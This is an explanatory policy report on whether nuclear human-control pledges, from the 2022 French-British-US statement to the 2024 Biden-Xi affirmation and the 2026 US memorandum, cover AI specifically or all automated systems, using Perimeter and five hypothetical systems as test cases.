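# Whether nuclear human-control pledges should cover generative AI or all AI

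## What is a nuclear human-control pledge, and which machines could it cover?

A nuclear human-control pledge is a political statement, policy or law that keeps humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, all five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have made such a pledge in some form (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and India and Pakistan have issued similar statements. The association describes a "broad but loose consensus" and says states have agreed no definitions, limits or guidelines for using AI tools in nuclear operations.

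The idea only recently became official policy. Chris McGuire, a former US official, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that in mid-2021, while working at the White House, he suggested the United States rule out AI for nuclear decision-making. He said Defense Department staff found the suggestion odd and wondered why anyone would do such a thing. By October 2022, the government had included a version of his proposal in the Nuclear Posture Review, its periodic statement of nuclear policy.

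How much a pledge achieves depends on which machines it covers and which tasks it reserves for people. The tasks are easier to describe than the machines because they happen in a fixed order.

### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control means the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and carry out the order. Specialists often call it NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. The US system is among the best documented. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows it through an imagined Russian first strike, in an account that can be divided into six steps.

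1. Detection. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a missile launch, and large radars in Alaska, Greenland and England watch the polar routes. The military wants confirmation from independent kinds of sensor, to keep false alarms down. An intercontinental missile may leave 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and a submarine-launched or hypersonic one only a few.
2. Assessment. Officers and officials confer over secure lines, first about the warning data and then, if the signs of a launch firm up, about the response. In 1979 an error with a training tape at the North American air defence command led as far as the first kind of conference and no further.
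3. Preparation of options. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, keeps a library of pre-planned strikes and can adapt options to the crisis at hand.
4. Decision. The president has sole authority. A military aide carries a briefcase with war plans and communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes from a card that he keeps on or near him, and picks an option.
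5. Transmission. The Pentagon's command centre, working with Strategic Command, turns the choice into a short encrypted message. It goes out over several radio and satellite paths at once, including very low frequencies that reach submerged submarines.
6. Execution. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people have to act together. Most US weapons also carry an electronic lock that opens only to an authorised command. Bombers can still turn back after take-off, but nobody can disable an intercontinental missile in flight.

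The term "employment decision" covers decisions to use nuclear weapons and to stop using them. Detection, assessment and the preparation of options inform such a decision, the president makes it, and transmission and execution carry it out. The words "informing" and "executing" appear in the pledges, including the joint statement that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to the NPT review conference in 2022.

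The boundaries between the items on this list are blurry. A staff that offers the president three options and leaves out a fourth has already shaped the decision. It is also unclear where "informing" ends. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that a "staggering number" of other networks, platforms and sensors feed into the nuclear enterprise or could do so. He treats the launch order as the end of a process that may take days or weeks in one crisis and minutes in another.

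### In, on and out of the loop

The vocabulary of most pledges comes from the debate on autonomous weapon systems, which are weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A human is "in the loop" if the system cannot act until a person authorises it. A human is "on the loop" if they supervise a system that acts by itself and can step in to stop it. A human is "out of the loop" if the system acts and nobody can intervene.

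These labels fit a weapon firing at a target better than a chain of six steps, because a different label can apply at each step. Russia's early-warning system, for example, raises the threat level automatically, according to Ryabikhin's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019). The operator reports over a separate channel that a warning has gone out and may argue that someone should block it as an error, which is a weak form of being on the loop. The designers originally planned a second channel, in which an operator would evaluate the missile situation visually, but later removed it. They reasoned that highly qualified people write, check and improve the algorithm, whereas an operator has less training and is subject to emotion.

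Russia requires people to act at the decision step. Three officials hold the briefcases that transmit permission to use nuclear weapons, and the command posts need a code from at least two of them. Russia can therefore truthfully claim that humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons, even while a machine determines, minute by minute, how serious a warning is. A phrase like "human in the loop" is vague unless the drafter specifies which step it applies to.

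### Technology scope and function scope

A pledge's technology scope is the range of machines it covers. Its function scope is the range of tasks it covers: informing, making or executing the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A pledge can cover a broad range of technologies but a narrow range of functions, or the reverse. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that states affirm a policy that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". This policy covers all technologies, since it rules out authorisation by any machine, whether it runs on relays or on a neural network. But it covers only authorisation, so a machine could still detect the attack, assess it, draft the options and relay the order. A ban on generative AI anywhere in nuclear command and control would cover one technology across every function. It would keep a chatbot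 out of the warning centre but still allow an older kind of automatic launcher.

Officials who worked on US policy wanted the pledge to cover only a narrow function. In the ChinaTalk conversation, McGuire called the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong because he expects AI to greatly benefit early warning and detection. He would place the limit at the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan is more worried about AI that informs that decision, because an error could pass from one system to the next and reach the president as settled fact. They disagree about which functions are the main concern, and neither argument depends on a special rule for one type of AI.

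### Kinds of machine

Classical automation is machinery or software that follows rules written by people and does not learn from data. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes its more elaborate form, the expert system, in which software applies if-then rules written by specialists. Airliner autopilots and nuclear power plants rely on such systems, and nuclear forces have used them for decades. They work well in predictable settings but often badly in new ones, because the rules cover only the situations the specialists foresaw.

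Horowitz and his co-authors count these rule-based systems as "first wave" AI, but many readers would not. Whether a pledge about "AI" covers a fifty-year-old control program therefore depends on the definition of AI, which the pledge usually does not give. Legal definitions of AI also have to include or exclude such programs.

Machine learning replaces handwritten rules with patterns that a program extracts from data. The dominant method uses neural networks, which are layers of simple numerical units whose settings the training process adjusts. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues judged such tools too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. An attacker can craft an input that a network misidentifies with high confidence, or tamper with the training data so that the network learns the wrong thing. Classical automation can't be attacked through training data because it has none,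 though it fails in other ways.

The remaining terms describe machine-learning systems from different angles, so one system can fall under several of them:

- Generative AI consists of models trained to produce new content, such as text, images or code, that resembles their training data.
- A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks.
- A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, such as text, images and sensor readings.
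- An AI agent is a system, usually built around such a model, that works through a task in several steps, choosing its next action and using other software with little or no human direction in between.

An assistant that reads a photograph of a broken pump, writes to the supplier and orders the spare part is all four at once.

### Perimeter

The best-known attempt to automate a nuclear launch, the Soviet system Perimeter, predates all of these models. Soviet engineers devised it in the 1970s to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike had killed the leadership. Western writers call it the Dead Hand.

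Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, pieced together how the system works from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and US officials corroborated key details. In a crisis the general staff sends a special radio station near Moscow a message that contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles and enables the station to act without further orders. If the station's instruments register both a loss of contact with the general staff and nuclear explosions nearby, the station forms a launch order and sends it through a buried antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets launch themselves, fly over the missile fields for about half an hour and broadcast the signal to fire. The combat missiles then take off without any action by their crews. Blair traced this sequence in a Soviet exercise of 13 November 1984, in which a command rocket relayed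 the order to a distant missile, which then flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

Accounts differ on what Perimeter left for humans to do. In Blair's version, a small team at the station carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else is automatic. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, who spoke at length with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces, gave a different account in *Wired* in 2009. According to the passage in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, Perimeter first looks for signs of a nuclear strike and then checks the line to the general staff. If the line works and no further sign of attack comes within perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system shuts down. If the line is dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, possibly a junior officer, who decides whether to press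 the button. Later scholars have tended towards Thompson's version. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, call the system semiautonomous.

Both accounts rely on insiders, and outsiders cannot settle the disagreement. The accounts may describe the same few people in the same bunker, whose work Blair's sources regard as routine and Yarynich regards as a choice. In both accounts, senior people have to switch the system on beforehand, and its checks are simple.

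Official information about Perimeter is scarce. Ryabikhin reports that the Russian defence ministry dates its introduction to 1986, and that the commander of the rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on combat duty. In 2009, Thompson told ABC News, in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, that it was in place but on lower alert. Ryabikhin also mentions a claim that AI software now runs the central component, but describes it as unconfirmed.

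The United States had the same fear of decapitation, but relied mostly on people to ensure it could retaliate. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, US commanders had advance authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions closely resemble Perimeter's, except that an officer made the check that the Soviet design made electronically.

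### Five test systems

Five imaginary systems make it possible to try out any wording on concrete cases.

- The fixed-rule launch system is Perimeter as Blair describes it, with no duty officer who can refuse. It takes in an activation signal, the state of the communication lines and readings from explosion sensors, and it puts out a launch order once its preset conditions hold. It sits at the making and executing end of the chain, and it is purely classical automation.
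- The statistical radar tracker takes in radar echoes and puts out tracks: where each object is, where it is heading and how uncertain the estimate is. It belongs to detection. Engineers wrote its equations but may have tuned some settings on recorded data, so it lies close to the border between classical automation and machine learning.
- The neural image classifier takes in satellite images and puts out a label with a score, for instance "missile launch, 0.93". It learned from labelled examples, so it is machine learning, but it does not produce new content in the way generative AI does. Its place is in detection and assessment.
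- The language-model summariser takes in intelligence reports and messages and puts out a page of prose for a commander. It is generative AI built on a foundation model. It would sit in assessment, though its sentences could easily travel on into the briefing on options.
- The multimodal agent takes in text, images and sensor data together and works on them over many steps. It puts out whatever its permissions allow, which could be a threat assessment, a ranked list of strike options or a command to another computer. Most of this is informing, but with the right network access the same agent could also transmit an order.

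Of the five machines, only the one with the simplest technology is designed to launch weapons. Adding Yarynich's duty officer to it puts a human back in the loop without changing the type of machine.

### What is publicly known in 2026

Governments keep the details of their nuclear systems secret, so any public account of AI in them is incomplete. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that integrating AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some of that work continues, such as on the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks, but the department mainly uses AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions.

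The US military has adopted AI quickly outside the nuclear field. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and used AI tools to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and build strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). The article predicts that AI agents will come next. War on the Rocks reported that in May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. A presidential memorandum of 5 June then ordered faster adoption. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapon systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

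Statements about AI in the nuclear systems themselves differ slightly. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Yet in March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, had told the Senate that his command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also spoke of opportunities to move towards adopting them in the nuclear systems architecture, and promised that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. Hays adds that the next generation of strategic communications satellites, due by the 2030s, is designed to allow for AI later. These statements seem to show an intention to use AI to support the decision, but there is little sign so far of finished systems.

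AI is more likely to influence nuclear decisions through systems adjacent to the nuclear ones. Shanahan considers its use there almost certain, and he worries that leaders may not know it has shaped what they see. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the preparation of nuclear options. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the Pentagon awarded contracts in 2025 to put language-model assistants into everyday military use, when many officers were already using such tools informally. Core US warning and communications satellites are strictly certified for nuclear use, but Hays points out that the military is now fielding distributed systems that may contribute to nuclear command and control without that certification. Similarly, a language-model summary written for another purpose could reach a nuclear planner without anyone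 having examined the model for that role.

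## What does the 2022 statement by France, the United Kingdom and the United States cover?

France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a three-page working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to the August 2022 NPT review conference in New York. The paper includes a list of nine items on reducing nuclear risk, and the seventh, paragraph 5(vii), is the 2022 joint statement. It begins "Consistent with long-standing policy", and in it the three governments promise to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ...".

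The paper does not mention AI or automation. In the two items before 5(vii), the governments undertake to give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider what to do (5(v)), and to keep the weapons secure against accidents and unauthorised detonations (5(vi)). A reader unfamiliar with the debate on military AI would take 5(vii) to be about people and procedures.

The joint statement therefore applies to any technology, from a bank of relays to a language model. Any limits come from which functions it covers, and that depends on a few words the governments did not define.

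### Phrase by phrase

"Long-standing policy" is the best clue to what the rest of the statement means, because the governments were claiming that they already did what they promised. Nuclear forces had by then used rule-based software for decades, so the promise must leave room for a good deal of automation, at least in the warning systems. The governments also drew no line between technologies, so their words are hard to read as banning a neural network from a job that an older program already did. One could object that people have less control over the network, because engineers can trace every rule in the older program and cannot do the same for the network. Whether that is so depends on what "control" means, but if it is, the same task could satisfy the pledge when the older program does it and breach the pledge when the network does.

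"Human control and involvement" combines a strong word with a weak one. Someone has control if they can direct or stop what happens, but is involved if they merely take part. The Russian warning operator, who can only object to an alert, is involved but has little control. Because the governments wrote "and", such an arrangement should fall short for any critical action. However, they did not say how much of either they require. An officer might read a threat assessment written by a language model, find it plausible and forward it. The officer took part and could have stopped the assessment, but the model's output still determined which reports were mentioned and how alarming they sounded.

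In the phrase "all actions critical to", the word "all" broadens the commitment and "critical" narrows it. "Critical" might mean indispensable, in which case redundancy shortens the list of covered actions, because no single sensor is indispensable when several kinds watch for the same attack. Or it might mean important, which covers more but requires somebody to judge importance in advance. The training tape behind the false alarm of 1979 would hardly have been on anyone's list of critical actions. Each government draws up its own list, if it has one, and has no duty to disclose it.

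"Executing" is the easier half of the next phrase to interpret. It covers transmitting the order and the work of the crews. The sensible reading is that people control the steps that commit the weapon. The governments can't mean human control of every technical act, since machines carry the order and guide the missile.

"Informing" covers much more. It clearly includes the warning that an attack is under way and the options that staff give the president. All four test systems that don't launch anything (the radar tracker, the image classifier, the summariser and the multimodal agent) could be used for this. It could also include work done long before a crisis, such as an intelligence estimate of what an adversary would do under pressure, or the library of pre-planned strikes. The governments did not say how far back it extends. The joint statement's wording is therefore far broader than the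 principle that only people may authorise nuclear use, but its coverage weakens in practice, because the further a task is from the decision, the easier it is to say that the task was not critical.

The governments promised human control and involvement in informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons, but did not mention making the decision, presumably because they thought "sovereign decisions" could only be human ones. The omission does little harm, because a fixed-rule launch system with no duty officer would still break the promise. It would inform and execute the decision, as well as make it, with nobody in control at that moment. Someone could reply that the leaders who switched the system on had exercised their control beforehand, but then the word "involvement" would mean almost nothing.

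There is also some doubt about which decisions "concern" employment. In its *National report pursuant to actions 5, 20 and 21* (2022), France explains that its president alone sets the alert level of the nuclear forces and decides on their use. An order to raise the alert level might count as a decision concerning employment or as preparation for one.

### How officials and analysts read it

Public statements by officials suggest a permissive reading of 5(vii), though they are not commentary on it. General Cotton evidently saw no conflict between existing policy and his plan to use AI to speed up human decisions. By including "informing", the governments covered an earlier step than Chris McGuire would have, but they asked only that people keep control and stay involved at that step. On this reading, a machine may do the informing, provided that a person is responsible for the output.

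Other states have no agreed standard for challenging that view. The Arms Control Association reports that the major nuclear-armed states are not actively discussing how to implement or enforce the principle. The three governments are free to interpret their own promise, and their interpretations could differ.

### American, British and French versions

Several official texts contain the formula or something close to it. The Arms Control Association quotes the British defence AI strategy, the US Nuclear Posture Review and the US report to the 2026 NPT review conference. The US House of Representatives' *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) quotes a State Department declaration on military AI to support its proposal. The Biden administration later included a version in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National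 Security* (2024).

| Date | Text | What people keep | Over what | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | British defence AI strategy | "human political control" | The weapons, "at all times" | Named, with no limit on its use |
| July 2022 | 2022 joint statement | "human control and involvement" | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on employment | Absent |
| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start and stop nuclear use | Absent from the sentence |
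| February 2023 | US declaration on military AI | "human control and involvement" | As in the joint statement | Subject of the whole document |
| October 2024 | White House framework | A human "in the loop" | As in the Nuclear Posture Review, without "all" | The only technology covered |
| May 2026 | US report to the NPT conference | A human "in the loop", "in all cases" | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use | Absent from the sentence |

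The dates show the order of publication but don't prove who borrowed from whom. The idea was circulating in Washington before any of these texts. When the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended its human-only rule in 2021, it called the rule "existing U.S. policy". The commission and the three governments thus agreed that the practice was old, though the written promise was new.

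British ministers promised human political control of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This wording allows for such use and leaves them free to put AI at any step, so long as politicians still control the weapons. They also encouraged other nuclear states to make similar commitments.

France has a similar tradition. In its 2022 report, it lists "political control" first among the principles of its deterrent and says that strict procedures prevent anyone from using a weapon without the president's order. It says it can disclose little about these procedures because they are so sensitive. France repeated the principle in a March 2025 report. According to the Arms Control Association, France also cited the 2022 promise before the 2026 conference, under a heading about control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them.

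Political control requires an elected leader, rather than a general or a crew, to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It does not limit how much of the leader's information may come from a machine. A French president who ordered a nuclear strike based on a machine-written assessment would still have exercised political control.

The American versions after July 2022 instead describe the arrangement between person and machine. For launching a weapon, "in the loop" is stricter than "control and involvement". The Pentagon's 2012 definition, which the Arms Control Association cites, is about weapons that need an operator to select and authorise specific targets. It has no obvious meaning for a radar tracker, which has no target to engage and revises its estimates faster than anyone could approve them. Requiring approval for every track would use up much of the warning time. More plausibly,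 the US government means that a person looks at the result before it reaches the president. Almost any machine could then be used to produce that result.

The joint statement doesn't specify who decides, but the Nuclear Posture Review names the president. The review also covers decisions to stop using nuclear weapons. Taken literally, that would rule out a machine that called off a strike without asking anyone, though many people would welcome one.

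The Trump administration's May 2026 report dropped the words "all actions critical to". The change could be read as widening the promise, because it would no longer be limited to critical actions, or as narrowing it, because one person somewhere in the process might now be enough. The Arms Control Association treats the sentence as a reaffirmation of the earlier policy, and the shorter wording may just be an abbreviation. Other governments had a chance to ask about it at a side event on the report, which the United States delegation held at the conference.

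### When the sentence moves into a document about AI

The State Department brought the formula into AI policy on 16 February 2023, in its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It kept almost the same wording but changed a promise ("we will") into advice for all states ("States should"). The department revised the declaration before relaunching it that November, and appears to have removed the nuclear sentence. In 2024, governments included the formula in the outcome document of a summit on military AI.

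The change of setting affects how people read the sentence. In its statement to the 2026 NPT conference, the European Union discussed human control over nuclear decisions under emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence", and welcomed the promise by France, the United Kingdom and the United States as progress on that subject. This does little harm, since a promise that covers every machine also covers AI. But a reader who knows the promise only from such statements could easily conclude that it doesn't cover a launcher built from relays.

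The White House changed the rule in its October 2024 framework, which prohibited national security agencies from "using AI with the intent or purpose to" do any of nine things. The last was to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use. Because this rule regulates AI, a Pentagon copy of Perimeter built out of simple switches would have violated the Nuclear Posture Review but not this rule. Whether the rule covered software with handwritten rules would depend on the legal definition of AI.

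The words about intent narrow the rule again. If an agency installed a summariser to save staff time and its officers gradually stopped reading the original reports, people would lose much of their control over what informs the president, even though nobody had used AI for that purpose. Within a larger information system, the rule also applied only to the AI functions. If a warning network contained one neural classifier, the framework would cover only the classifier and whatever relied on it.

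Other parts of the framework addressed the slower erosion of human control. Agencies had to test "high-impact" AI in realistic conditions, train its operators and guard against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. High-impact AI includes any AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security. The framework's examples of high-impact use do not include nuclear warning or planning, but an AI assessment that largely determined the advice to the president would seem to fit the definition.

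Another item on the prohibited list barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs without warning readers of this. The rule covered any kind of AI, but it was directly relevant to language models because a summariser is the most obvious system to produce such a document. It was close to the disclosure that General Shanahan later asked for, but narrower, because a report that an analyst had lightly edited might no longer be based "solely" on AI.

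Some press coverage described the nuclear rule too narrowly. Stars and Stripes (2024) called it a ban on systems that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons, which omits the part of the rule about informing the decision to use them. MeriTalk, reporting on a senior official's briefing, kept the longer wording.

The AI framework had one advantage over the joint statement because it told named departments what they must not do, whereas the statement was a political promise by the three governments to other states. However, the framework did not give anyone a right to enforce the rule in court.

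### The memorandum of June 2026

That advantage depended on the next administration keeping the framework. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a memorandum that rescinds and replaces Biden's memorandum on the same subject "and associated guidance". Trump did not mention the framework by name, but "associated guidance" very likely includes it. Its drafters wrote it to meet a requirement in Biden's memorandum, and the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* describes it as a subsidiary document of that memorandum. The nuclear prohibition has therefore most likely lapsed, along with the warning labels on AI-only intelligence.

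There is little sign that the new memorandum was aimed at the nuclear rule, since it does not mention nuclear weapons. In the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the administration made two complaints about Biden's policy, both unrelated to who may launch a missile. It said the policy had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single vendors.

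Trump's memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. This is closer to having a human on the loop than a human in the loop, because the system can act without waiting for human approval. It may be a reasonable general standard for military software, but for a nuclear launch it would be much weaker than the rule it replaced, since there may be nothing left to correct once a missile has launched.

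The president ordered a revised directive on autonomous weapons, a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex, all due by 3 September. Officials could restore the nuclear rule in any of these, but the public would not see it if they put it in the annex.

The technology-neutral promise is more secure than the version the White House wrote specifically for AI, which lasted about nineteen months. In May 2026, a month before the memorandum, the same administration told the NPT parties that it would keep a human in the loop in all cases. That commitment is nuclear policy and does not depend on any AI guidance, so the rescission does not affect it. Congress had also put a narrower principle, about human action in executing the president's decisions, into the defence act for fiscal year 2025, and a memorandum cannot repeal an act.

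## What did the US and Chinese leaders affirm in November 2024?

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit and two months before Biden left office. Their statement was one sentence long and, according to the White House readout, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The presidents named no technology in it, just as the three Western governments had named none in 2022. This time, though, the White House placed the sentence in the middle of a paragraph on AI. Just before it, the leaders affirm the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and just after it, they call for prudence in developing military AI. Anyone reading the paragraph will take the nuclear sentence to be about AI as well, and US officials clearly had AI in mind, but its wording applies to any machine.

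### The American and Chinese versions

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same sentence as the White House readout, except that the presidents "stressed" the need for human control rather than "affirmed" it. The Chinese-language account by Han and Yang, reporters for the state news agency Xinhua, includes the same content in a longer sentence. A short English Xinhua item on the Chinese government's website, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), adds three words that appear in neither government's readout.

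| Version | Human control of nuclear use | What else the leaders agreed on AI |
|---|---|---|
| White House readout | A sentence of its own ("affirmed") | AI risks, AI safety, cooperation, "AI for good", prudence in military AI |
| Chinese ministry, English | A sentence of its own ("stressed") | Cooperation and "AI for good" |
| Xinhua, Chinese | Last clause of a sentence on AI governance | Cooperation and "AI for good" |
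| Xinhua brief, English | Human control, "instead of AI" | Cooperation and "AI for good" |

China therefore left out the American points on AI safety and military AI that come before and after the nuclear sentence. Yet the Chinese-language version connects nuclear control more closely to AI than the American version does, because its nuclear clause is part of a sentence about AI governance.

The Chinese clause (应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定) is slightly ambiguous. It can mean that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, or that the two sides should keep to a decision that humans control the use of these weapons. The ministry's English translation supports the first reading, which matches the American wording.

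### How "the decision to use" narrows the pledge

Biden and Xi affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had earlier promised human control over the actions that inform and execute such a decision, without mentioning the making of the decision itself. Read strictly, the two texts barely overlap, although all four governments presumably assume that a person decides.

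The shorter wording contains no qualifier like "critical", so neither government can excuse a launch decision made by a machine by calling it unimportant. But the presidents did not say which human must be in control or mention decisions to stop using nuclear weapons, which the US Nuclear Posture Review covers.

Three of the five test systems, the radar tracker, the neural image classifier and the language-model summariser, inform a decision but don't make one, so either government could clearly use them without breaching the sentence. This would be true even if the classifier's label were the only evidence of an attack, or if the commander read only the summary. The sentence would also allow the multimodal agent to assess the threat, rank the strike options and transmit an order given by a person, but not to choose a strike and order it on its own.

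The fixed-rule launch system looks like a clear breach, since no person decides at the time of launch. Leaders who switched it on beforehand set the conditions for a launch, but they did not decide whether this particular alarm is real. The defence that they exercised their control in advance is therefore unconvincing, though it is stronger here than against the 2022 joint statement, because Biden and Xi left out the word "involvement".

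The presidents gave no sign that they meant their sentence to cover AI systems that advise on a decision. One could still read it that way, because if a model has chosen which facts and options reach the president, nobody may fully control the decision any more. That worry is reasonable, but the former US officials who worked on the sentence want AI in advisory roles. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that AI might detect an attack sooner and so give a president more time. He also suggested that it could identify targets that other weapons had already destroyed.

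It is also unclear how many decisions the singular "the decision" covers. Chris McGuire, in the same conversation, insisted that a human decide on the first use of a nuclear weapon but expected people to delegate later decisions, some of them perhaps to AI. Vaddi imagined a president approving a general option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would strike their targets without further approval. The United States has no nuclear delivery system of that kind, and he was thinking some 30 years ahead. This arrangement would arguably satisfy the Lima sentence, because a human would have made the initial decision to use nuclear weapons.

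### "Humans, not AI"

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, briefed reporters after the meeting. According to the White House transcript, he called the sentence a step forward on "AI safety and risk" and said it was the first time the two countries had made a statement about the intersection of AI and nuclear doctrine. When he stated the principle itself, however, he mentioned human control over the decision but not AI.

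Eight news headlines about the affirmation named AI, which the presidents had not, though the eight are not a systematic sample. *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), a Reuters report in BusinessLIVE, attributes the contrast between humans and AI to the White House, then quotes the sentence, which does not mention AI. The Bangkok Post and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran Reuters reports under similar headlines, and Asia Financial also used "Humans, Not AI". Free Malaysia Today, MPR News, heise online and GZERO Media worded their headlines differently but also named AI. Nover's (2024) article for GZERO Media was headlined *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

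These paraphrases changed the scope of the pledge in two ways. "Humans, not AI" narrows the range of technologies covered, because it would leave out a launcher made of relays and explosion sensors, which few people would call AI. Saying no to "AI-powered nukes" widens the range of functions covered, because it suggests a ban on using AI to guide missiles or run warning networks, which neither president promised.

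### Two years of negotiation

The Biden administration had wanted to go further and reach a global accord under which AI programs could never authorise nuclear use without a human in the decision loop. Sullivan set out that aim in a 2023 speech, which the Deccan Herald reported. Biden and Xi met that November at Woodside, near San Francisco, but did not set up formal talks on the question. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* cites a New York Times report that Sullivan would instead keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official.

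This was unsurprising, according to Lawfare. The two governments had apparently talked little about military AI, and even a non-binding statement on nuclear AI was an ambitious first step. The United States had also already made a unilateral promise, which presumably left it with little to offer in return.

The two sides also wanted different things from nuclear diplomacy. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitment, according to The News International. Analysts at the consultancy Eurasia Group said in GZERO Media's *"Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot"* that China already agreed with the substance, citing a UN speech that March in which its ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for keeping "relevant weapon systems" under human control at all times. One of the analysts, Jeremy Chan,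 thought Beijing might still hold back because Washington refused to promise never to use nuclear weapons first and would not cut its stockpile. The two governments held arms control talks in November 2023, but China declined to continue them because of US arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

In September 2024, China refused to endorse the declaration of a summit on military AI in Seoul, as AFP reported in Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The declaration included the broader 2022 wording. Two months later, Xi accepted the narrower sentence. China may have objected to "informing and executing", but the refusal alone doesn't establish that, because China turned down a whole document on military AI, negotiated among dozens of governments.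 When a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing's position had moved, he said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one.

Vaddi said the United States had worked for "a couple of years" to get a Chinese statement similar to its own, and that the result was "much simpler, less expansive". Most of what is known about the negotiation comes from the American side. Neither he nor Sullivan explained why particular words were left out.

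### A minimum, or nothing new?

Sullivan explained the statement's brevity by telling reporters, "You need to start somewhere." He hoped the two governments could build on a basic principle in their work on nuclear risk and AI safety. Vaddi set a lower standard, saying that in arms control with China, getting the same sentence into both countries' readouts counts as a win. McGuire added that Beijing is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

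Because the statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments could agree to it without disclosing what information reaches the person deciding. A promise about "informing" that decision would raise questions about which sensors and software feed the warning system. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes both countries as opaque about the role of AI in nuclear command and control.

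The less generous reading is that the sentence committed neither country to anything. The United States had already promised more in its Nuclear Posture Review. China gave up no known plan, and Sullivan did not believe that anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. The presidents defined no terms and set up no inspections. RSIS calls the statement a political declaration rather than a binding treaty, and Vaddi, who worked to secure it, said "I wouldn't call it an agreement". Even Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, conceded that it may sound like an easy win.

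The less generous reading seems correct about what each government had to do differently. The sentence did change what China said in public, and it gave others a text to quote. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called it an important point of convergence, but noted signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. The Straits Times reports her view in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, alongside proposals that build on the sentence, including one for a shared definition of human control.

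### Standing since January 2025

Sullivan said in Lima that he had received no assurances from the incoming Trump administration. Neither government appears to have disowned the sentence since, but they don't appear to have repeated it jointly in writing.

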